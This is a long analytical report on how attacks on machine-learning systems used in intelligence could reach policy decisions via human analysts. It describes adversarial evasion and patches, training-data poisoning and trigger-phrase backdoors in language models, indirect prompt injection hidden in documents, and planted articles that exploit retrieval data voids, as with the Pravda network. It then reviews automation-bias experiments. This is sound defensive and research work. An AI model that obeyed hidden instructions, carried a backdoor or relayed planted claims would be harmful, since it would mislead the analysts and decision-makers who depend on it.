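# How attacks on machine learning systems spread through human analysts into policy decisions

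## How does a machine's output become part of a policy decision?

Intelligence services and armed forces use machine learning to sort satellite and drone imagery, translate and summarise reports, and flag possible threats. Human analysts base their assessments on the results, and ministers and commanders act on those assessments, usually without seeing the imagery or the software. An attacker who falsifies the machine's output may therefore influence a decision without approaching anyone involved in it.

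Policymakers relied on other people for information long before computers. *ai and expertise*, an article that a counterintelligence analyst wrote for the CIA's own journal under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves, so they have an intelligence service observe for them and do part of the interpretation. With machine learning, the analyst in turn delegates some of that work to software, and policymakers may not know it.

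### Models and training

A machine learning (ML) system consists of software whose makers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it, plus the data feeds and displays around that software. Its central part is the model, which *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes as a set of adjustable parameters, numbering from a few to hundreds of billions. The model's accuracy depends on how well these parameters are tuned.

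Engineers tune a model's parameters by training it on examples. To build a model that finds vehicles in satellite images, they gather thousands of images in which people have already marked the vehicles. The program guesses where the vehicles are in each image, measures how far the guess is from the marks, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the guesses usually come close to the marks. Lohn points out that this procedure does not separate the patterns engineers want from those that merely happen to be in the data. If most of the missile launchers in the training images stand on concrete, the model may respond partly to concrete. After training, engineers either freeze the parameters or keep updating them while the model is in use.

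A classifier is a model that assigns each input a category from a fixed list, along with a score. Lohn gave a common image classifier a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University, and it returned "castle" with 85.8% confidence. The classifier had no category for schools or universities. The score reflected how well "castle" fitted compared with the other available labels, not the chance that the building was a castle.

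A language model, which is trained to predict how a text continues, can summarise, translate and answer questions about documents. Its summaries are harder for an analyst to check than an image classifier's labels, which can be compared with the picture. A summary may leave out something important, and to find the omission the analyst has to read the original documents, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

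Models also fail when no one is attacking them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work on Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators can only sometimes see such a drop in performance. These ordinary failures help attackers avoid detection, because an analyst who notices a wrong result has no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

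### From collection to a decision

Intelligence work follows fairly standard steps, though each service names them differently. Collection gathers raw material such as satellite images, intercepted communications, reports from human sources and public websites. Processing makes it usable, for instance by transcribing a recording or marking the objects in an image. In analysis, a person compares the processed material with what the service already holds and judges what it means. Senior colleagues then review the draft, and other offices may comment on it. The result is finished intelligence, an assessment written and reviewed for decision-makers. It reaches a minister as a paper or a spoken briefing. In a military headquarters the path is often shorter, and the same data may appear on a commander's screen and lead to an order within the hour.

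The material gets shorter at each step. A minister may read one page condensed from a longer draft, which is based on dozens of reports and perhaps several thousand images. Provenance (the record of where information came from and what was done to it) tends to shrink too. Someone who reads "imagery shows eighteen launchers" can't tell whether a person or a program counted them.

The people in this chain are also its main protection. Lohn stresses that a model is normally one component of a larger system, and that well-designed systems contain redundancy. For example, a self-driving car that misreads an altered stop sign may still brake because its radar detects crossing traffic or because the driver intervenes. In intelligence, the analyst and the reviewer can intervene as the driver does, but how well they do so depends partly on how much of their own material now comes from machines.

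### Where machine learning now sits

The US military first used ML at the processing stage of the chain and now uses it at later stages too. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, is now a command-and-control platform. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images draw yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones. A recommender proposes a weapon for each target.

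Maven also processes text, about 6 million pages a day according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The article reports that the Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so units now write into the same platform that analysts read from. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, a senior official said at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). This consolidation saves time, but it may also mean that an analyst who once compared the results of two systems now has only one to look at.

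GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, is used for more ordinary paperwork. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, versions of ChatGPT and Grok. In September an official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher official figure a day later. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so the two figures must come from different dates or counting methods.

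The portal's classification level matters more than its popularity in determining how a model's output reaches policymakers. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that ChatGPT and Grok are accredited there for controlled unclassified information, which keeps them away from most secret reporting. Harper's official said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. These models learn partly from publicly available text, and ExecutiveGov notes the concern that outsiders could tamper with that text.

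Some machine-written text already goes straight to policymakers. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use of GenAI.mil.

The CIA has taken AI further into analysis. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as expecting "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. The assistants are to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people keep the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. If the same model both drafts an assessment and verifies it, an error in the draft has a fair chance of surviving the check. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's director,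 John Ratcliffe, has argued that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach.

Most of these figures come from officials promoting the programmes. User counts also show only how many people log in, not how often a model's output ends up in an assessment that somebody acts on. We found no public figure for that.

### Informing and deciding

A decision-support system gives people information, rankings or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Probasco and colleagues distinguish it from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds, where software acts with no person in between. Their examples of decision support range from mapping enemy forces and summarising news coverage to proposing courses of action and giving early warning of preparations for war. Palantir places Maven in the same category. In a Reuters report that Newsmax carried as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI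 as Core Military System* (2026), the company says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets.

The distinction is sound in law and in organisation charts, but it can weaken when time is short. A person who approves a machine's recommendation makes a decision only if they had a real chance to refuse it. Tom's Hardware cites an admiral's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and, separately, a report that about 20 people using it matched the output of a cell that once had 2,000. If 20 people had to judge 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. This is an illustration, since no source says that any team worked at the full rate. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets struck in 38 days in the 2026 operation against Iran averages about 340 a day, far below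 that rate.

### A running example

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case in which a country watches a missile base across its border. Satellites photograph the base every week, and a classifier counts the mobile launchers in the images. A language model combines the count with intercepted messages and press reports into a short summary. An analyst uses the summary to write an assessment, a senior colleague reviews it, and a minister reads it and decides whether to move forces towards the border.

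Suppose the base holds six launchers and an attacker makes the classifier count eighteen. The summary describes a threefold build-up. The analyst, who has seen the rival's angry speeches that month, writes that preparations for an attack are likely, and the minister sends a brigade. An attacker might also want the classifier to count six launchers when there are eighteen, so that the minister leaves the forces where they are. This attack is harder to notice because nothing happens when it succeeds.

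### The path as a product of probabilities

Four things have to happen for the false count to reach a decision. The attacker has to make the output false (F), the analyst has to accept it (A), review has to pass it (R), and the minister has to act before anyone corrects it (T). The chance of all four is

P(F) × P(A given F) × P(R given F and A) × P(T given F, A and R).

With invented values the product works out as follows.

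| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes the output false | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| The analyst accepts it | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Review passes it | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Action comes before correction | 0.5 | 0.03 |

About one attempt in 33 succeeds, although each step has at least a 30% chance of success. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if 50 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 78% (1 − 0.97^50).

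The word "given" in the formula matters because multiplying is correct only if each value describes what happens in the cases that survived the earlier steps. If the reviewer reads the same machine summary as the analyst, a false count that convinced the analyst will often convince the reviewer too, and the chance of passing review might be 0.8 instead of 0.4. That change alone doubles the result to 6% per attempt and raises the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts to about 95%. The value for the analyst depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. The value for the last step depends on how much time the organisation leaves between a finding and an action.

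Real attempts are not independent either, and assuming that they are can cause a large error. The 0.3 for a false output might mean that each attempt has a 30% chance of fooling the classifier. It might also mean that there is a 30% chance that the attacker's method always fools this classifier and a 70% chance that it never does. The chance of success per attempt is 3% under both readings. But the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls from 78% under the first reading to about 30% under the second, because repeating a method that never fools the classifier gains nothing. If the method does fool it, the attacker can expect five successes in 50 attempts.

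Detection lowers the figure further, since one exposed attempt may lead the service to recheck everything that came from the same source. Other links raise it, because attackers learn from their failures, and a false count that the analyst accepted and the minister ignored stays in the files, where next month's false count will seem to agree with it. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 78%.

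The model does not account for whether the false count changed the decision. A minister who had already decided to move the brigade would have moved it anyway. The product is best read as the chance that a false output becomes part of the basis for a decision, which is higher than the chance that it changes the decision.

### What the public record contains

We found no publicly reported case, up to late November 2026, in which someone deliberately falsified an ML system's output and that output passed through an analyst and a review into a policy or military decision. Parts of this path are well documented. The nearest recent event concerns the first step. On 24 November 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reported that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, had confirmed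 a breach of a system for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public and commercially sold material. Open-source analysts need an internet connection to do their work, whereas classified networks generally don't have one (*Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system*, WPXI, 2026).

Officials have not disclosed what the intruders saw, whether they copied anything or who they were, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. None of these accounts reports altered data or a changed assessment, so the breach is evidence only that outsiders can reach a system analysts rely on.

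The lack of a complete case is weak reassurance, because a service that discovered one would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and a service that missed one would probably record it as an ordinary analytical mistake. Without a complete case, the four probabilities have to be estimated from different sources: laboratory attacks for the false output, experiments on human reliance for the analyst, accidents and past intelligence failures for review, and wargames for the decision. Multiplying a success rate measured on a public image classifier by an acceptance rate measured on volunteers would not give a reliable estimate for any actual ministry.

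## How can an attacker make the machine's output false?

The first of the four probabilities, the chance that the attacker makes the output false, depends mainly on what the attacker can change. Some attackers can change a trained model's inputs. Others can change its training data or the documents it retrieves before it answers.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on which false output they want. For example, someone who wants a brigade sent to the border needs the classifier to count eighteen launchers. A count of zero would not help and might start an investigation. Researchers call an attack targeted if it must produce a chosen error, and untargeted if any error will do. Success rates for untargeted attacks overstate how easily someone could bring about a particular decision.

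### Evasion

Evasion means altering the input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output. It is rather like training in reverse, because the attacker's program keeps the model's parameters fixed and calculates which small changes to an image would increase the error. Changing one pixel rarely matters, but slight changes to all of an image's many thousands of pixels can together change the label the model assigns.

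In a 2020 demonstration of this attack, Lohn altered a photograph of Healy Hall that a classifier had labelled "castle" with 85.8% confidence. The same classifier labelled the altered version "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence, although the two versions look the same to a person. Lohn used openly published techniques and a free online processor. He also had a copy of the model and could feed the altered file straight into it, advantages that an outsider seldom has against a government system.

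In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much a copy of the target model helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on a public collection of about 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. It labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Attacks built with an exact copy of the model cut this to 8%, which is worse than random guessing. An attacker without a copy can train a stand-in on similar pictures and hope that whatever fools the stand-in also fools the original. Even attacks built with a stand-in that had a different design and was trained on the attacker's own data cut accuracy to 18%.

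Two features of this test favour the attacker. The images are very uniform, so any two models trained on them may turn out much alike, as the RAND team acknowledge. A stand-in for a model trained on secret satellite imagery would probably match it less closely. The test also counted any wrong label as a success.

### Evasion outside the laboratory

For the rest of their work, the RAND team assumed that the attacker could not enter the defender's network and had to change real objects or signals. In their scenario, one side hides a valuable asset while the other searches for it with aerial photographs, radar and intercepted communications.

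The researchers used patches against photographs. These are printed patterns designed to distract object-detection models. When the researchers added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero in all three models they tested. They then printed the patches, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove around a remote property. They assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the models. The patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer pick out the pattern. The team estimated that at real surveillance distances a patch might have to be the size of a football field, which would rule out hiding moving objects.

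They also calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still expose the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in neighbouring frames are independent, which is doubtful because those frames look nearly the same. The calculation also doesn't help a service that gets one still picture a week, as in the missile-base case. That service is better protected by the size a patch would need to be, because a satellite is much further away than a drone.

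For radar images, the team simulated a one-foot metal reflector on each vehicle. The model's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Reflectors also appear as bright spots, which would draw a person's attention to the place the attacker wants to hide.

The results for sound were less clear. Software that identifies speakers by voice was right 82% of the time on clean recordings in Mandarin. A specially calculated, inaudible disturbance reduced this to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The crude methods did more damage with less effort, but other researchers had designed the calculated attack to fool transcription software. The RAND team used it to make a recording of "we plan on retreating" come out in transcription as "continue forward", with no difference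 a listener would notice. Replacing a message with one the attacker chose is far more useful for influencing a decision than hiding it with noise. The attack failed when the team played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. Newer methods have worked over the air, but mostly in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the loudspeaker.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies, and that older methods of deception are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. For imagery, this is strong evidence that the real chance of a false output is well below the laboratory figures. An attack usually can't be reused once the defender notices it, because engineers can retrain the model on examples of it.

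The study did not test decoys, which make a system detect things that are not there, the effect the attacker in the missile-base case wants. It also did not test tampering by someone already inside the network, partly because such an intruder could do more destructive things. That reasoning fits a saboteur better than a deceiver, who needs the network to keep running and its users to keep trusting it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker with access, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder who can edit the image files can perhaps also edit the launcher count, without calculating any changes to pixels.

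### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that it behaves wrongly later. In Lohn's example, an attacker gets malware past antivirus software without tampering with the software itself. The attacker first spreads a harmless program that resembles the planned malware. The software learns that programs of this type are safe, and then lets the real malware through.

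Poisoning can cause widespread errors. If a contractor had labelled fuel trucks as launchers in the missile-base classifier's training images, the classifier would overcount launchers at every base with fuel trucks. Engineers would probably notice this in testing. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the output only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. For example, the classifier might count correctly except in images that show a certain marking on a roof. Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor because their images lack the marking.

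To use a backdoor, an attacker needs access twice, first to put poisoned data into the training set and later to put the trigger into one of the model's inputs. In between, the attacker may have no way of knowing whether the poisoning created the backdoor.

For language models, getting into the training data may be the easier part, since much of it comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or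 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable text is. They considered a rise of 50 a visible breakdown, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

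The number of documents used in Anthropic's study, 250, has become better known than the backdoor they produced. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news article, cites the study as showing that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. The models learned to write nonsense when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. An analyst who received random words instead of a summary would report a fault, so this backdoor could interrupt an assessment but could hardly falsify one. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and meant to trigger low-stakes behaviour.

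Other experiments by Souly and colleagues come somewhat closer to a deception an attacker could use. They further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. It almost never switched without one. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to behave as an assistant, so that the model complied with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. In both cases the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. So a trigger can change what a model does while leaving its text fluent. None of the experiments made a model report a specific false fact about a specific place, and none of the models trained from scratch had more than 13 billion parameters. When the researchers continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened,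 which is another problem for an attacker who plants a backdoor months in advance.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) is more alarmed. He calls poisoning a practical method that is no longer hypothetical, and warns of poison that lies dormant until a crisis. His four main cases are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image collection, a study of dosing models for the drug warfarin, and a Russian propaganda network. They show that outsiders can get bad data into ML systems, but none involved an intelligence assessment.

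### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in a web page or report, often where a human reader would not see them. A model that later processes the document may follow those instructions. In the missile-base case, hidden text in a local news article might make the summariser leave out the paragraph explaining that the launchers are there for a yearly exercise.

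The attacker only has to guess that a language model will read the page and roughly what its users will ask it to do, and does not need a copy of the model or access to its training data. The effect can be fairly specific, and the analyst would see a fluent summary with nothing odd about it. If the software also lets the model search files or send messages, the hidden text may influence those actions too.

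How often an attack works depends on the model, the wording and the surrounding software, all of which keep changing. A success rate measured on one commercial product is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. Intelligence services do not usually publish tests of their own summarising tools, so outsiders cannot quantify the risk to them.

### False documents where a model will look

Many tools search the web or a document store before they answer, and pass what they find to the model together with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It keeps answers up to date, but it also lets an attacker influence them by publishing an article that makes a false claim and turns up in the search. The article doesn't need to contain hidden instructions.

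The attack works best on topics that little else has been written about, which researchers call data voids. One false article will have little effect if a hundred newspapers have covered the same event, but it may be all the model finds if nobody else has.

The Pravda network is the best-documented large-scale attempt to make a machine's output false. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts, and they put out over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people read the sites. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found them so awkward for human visitors that it suspected machines were the intended audience. It named the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. In Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'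 *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, members of the group still described the intent as "potential".

### How much the Pravda network achieved

The Decoder reported that in March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the network's claims.

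Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed NewsGuard's findings in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure questions designed to slip past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they put 13 questions to four chatbots several times each and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

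All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues inferred that the chatbots cited Pravda because better sources were lacking, not because anyone had successfully groomed them. The evidence for a data void is good, but the two explanations are compatible, since a void explains why a chatbot cites a planted article but someone still has to plant it. Lawfare has argued that accidental voids and deliberate grooming both occur.

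Part of the disagreement comes from treating two attacks as one. If Pravda's articles had changed what the models learned in training, their claims should appear in answers to many kinds of question. If the models find the articles by searching, the claims should appear mainly where other sources are missing, which is what Alyukov and colleagues saw. NewsGuard, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), used the term "retrieved data", although the headline has "training data".

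Tests from 2026 give higher figures, but they also used questions chosen to be difficult. The British think tank Demos questioned five models in English, French and German about 50 stories from another Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, 16.6% of answers used the outlet's material in a way that could spread it, 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52% rejected the claims. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public ChatGPT service.

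The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) examined data voids directly. It reported how Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large answered questions about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and almost nowhere else. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70% of them repeated the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral did so in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of each model's 128 answers.

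One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI it had not. Of Mistral's eight answers, some stated as fact that Russia had taken the village, others attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, and at least one said there was no evidence for it. An analyst who asks only once has no sign that the next answer might contradict the first. Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so a list of links would not always show where a statement came from.

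A smaller GDI test suggests that a site's false claims may reach a model's answers indirectly. The group blocked 191 known sites from Claude's searches, which cut the number of answers whose searches turned up those sites from 30 of 34 to one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to show whether the block had an effect. The claims may have reached the model through other sites that had copied them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents one such path, through Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages as sources.

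The rates of 5%, 17%, 33% and 70% do not show a rising trend, because the researchers chose different questions and counted different things. None of them planted a document and compared the answers before and after, so none measured how much an attacker gains by publishing one. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive about 504,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. That estimate is the product of several rough figures, including an 18% rate from another group's test, and it does not measure whether users believe the answers.

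The findings of Alyukov and colleagues are reassuring for the general public, because a falsehood gets through only if someone asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. But intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions. A remote missile base is close to a perfect data void, and the side that owns the base is well placed to fill it with false information.

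### Have language models changed RAND's finding?

The RAND team found evasion impractical for reasons that mostly concern physical objects. A printed pattern blurs with distance, works only from some angles and has to suit a particular model. A false article, by contrast, reaches the model exactly as written, and its author needs no technical knowledge of the model. The team's conclusion therefore no longer holds for systems that read open sources.

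The other half of RAND's finding, that ordinary deception is often cheaper, has held up well. Publishing a false story is ordinary deception, and governments did it long before language models existed. But a machine may now collect the story and summarize it for the analyst without showing the clumsy website that would have given it away.

A planted article has limited effect on a service that watches a missile base, because the service also has satellite images and intercepted messages that the article does not alter. RAND recommended combining several types of sensor for this reason. The article matters most when the other sources are ambiguous or when the question is about intentions, which satellite images do not show.

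### What each attack is worth to someone who wants to move a decision

An attacker who wants to influence a minister needs a false output that is specific and still looks sound if the analyst checks it. The table rates the attacks on both points. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Control over the false message | What the analyst finds in the original |
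|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on a real object | The object, and a good copy of the model | Low, mostly hides things | The object, in plain view |
| Altered image file | The service's network | High | The true number of launchers |
| Backdoor in a language model | Training data, and later an input containing the trigger | Unproven for plausible text | Documents that do not support the summary |
| Hidden instructions | A document the model will read | Moderate | A document that differs from its summary |
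| Planted article | A website the model will search | High | The same false claim |
| Dummy launchers | The attacker's own base | High | What look like real launchers |

Most attacks that exploit a model's weaknesses produce an output that doesn't match the source material. In Lohn's demonstration, the model labeled a picture a triceratops, but anyone who looked at it saw a building. An analyst who opens the satellite image and counts six launchers defeats the attack, whatever the classifier reported. Planted articles and dummy launchers falsify the material itself, so the machine's output matches it and the analyst's check confirms the error. An attacker who expects a careful analyst would do better to set up a few convincing dummies and plant some local news stories about troop movements than to manipulate pixels.

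How useful an attack on the model is depends largely on how often analysts check the original source. They are often unlikely to check it when the attacker's aim is to hide something. In RAND's scenario, people review only the images in which the software has found an object, because there are far too many others to go through. If the classifier misses twelve launchers, no alert prompts anyone to open the image. Summaries carry a similar risk.

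## When do analysts accept a false output?

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits. They found that people who accept a machine's output without checking it make two kinds of mistake.

An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt from the machine, as when the analyst in the missile-base case copies the false count of eighteen into the assessment without opening the image. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as launchers that the classifier failed to count. An attacker needs an error of commission to get the minister to send a brigade, and an error of omission to keep the brigade at home.

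People also reject sound advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An analyst who ignores every machine count is safe from false ones but will overlook real build-ups that the classifier has found. How much an analyst trusts a machine is therefore a poor measure of how well she uses it. Suppose she receives 100 findings, of which ten are false. If she rejects 20 at random, she will on average throw out 18 sound findings and catch only two false ones. If she instead checks the originals and rejects 20 that include all ten false ones, she is much harder to deceive, though she trusts the machine no less.

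### Students and pilots who followed a faulty aid

The best-known experiment is by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

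The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 41% of those six events on average, compared with 3% for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

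These students expected the aid to be wrong sometimes. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more mistakes. Yet the aid improved the students' overall results from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, so an organisation that looked only at the average would have good reason to adopt it. An attacker cares about the few cases in which the aid is wrong, and can try to choose them.

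Skitka then tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Working with a second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and neither did being told to verify the aid's output. Students who had both errors explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid failed to alert them.

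Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, and afterwards said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

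Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, so careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. If analysts do the same, an analyst's honest statement that they checked an image is weak evidence that they did.

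Errors of omission may have less to do with trust than the term "over-reliance" implies. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term misdescribes some of these errors and leads organisations to prescribe training that does not address the cause. It is sensible for an analyst to open only the images that the machine flags, as long as the machine rarely misses anything. If an attacker makes the machine miss one particular thing, even a careful analyst following this routine will miss it too.

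### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to national security than students flying a cockpit simulator. Its survey experiment included about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

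In each round, participants gave their own answer and then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The recommendation was either right or wrong and came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

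Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI from their knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence. In their view, people who know a little about AI trust it most, while people who know more also know its limits. The 16% is less certain than the other rates because few participants scored that high. Only 25 people in the sample answered both knowledge questions correctly.

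These percentages count changes towards both right and wrong answers, so they measure how readily people defer to AI, not how often it misleads them. A smaller result comes closer to measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad, which is the skill an analyst needs. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little AI background moved to the right answer in about half of the changes that affected correctness. For those with more background, the share was nearly 70%, so knowledge of AI seems to have helped.

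Participants also deferred more in harder rounds and when they had done worse during practice. Describing the AI as extensively tested made them only about two percentage points more likely to change their answers. When both advisers were described as extensively tested, participants followed the human more often than the AI, but they preferred the AI when both were described as still in testing.

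The main limitation is that the participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argued that this mattered little, because fairly junior personnel would do such a task and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt their argument.

### Cadets did better than the public

In 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

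Those percentages are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. The relevant measure for an attack is the chance of accepting the output *given* that it is false. In the researchers' statistical model, this chance is estimated at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' rate is still less than half the public's, but both rates are about twice the percentages above.

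Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4% versus 45.1%), and conclude that people are more inclined to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because they counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, and their totals appear to include people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that keeping an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

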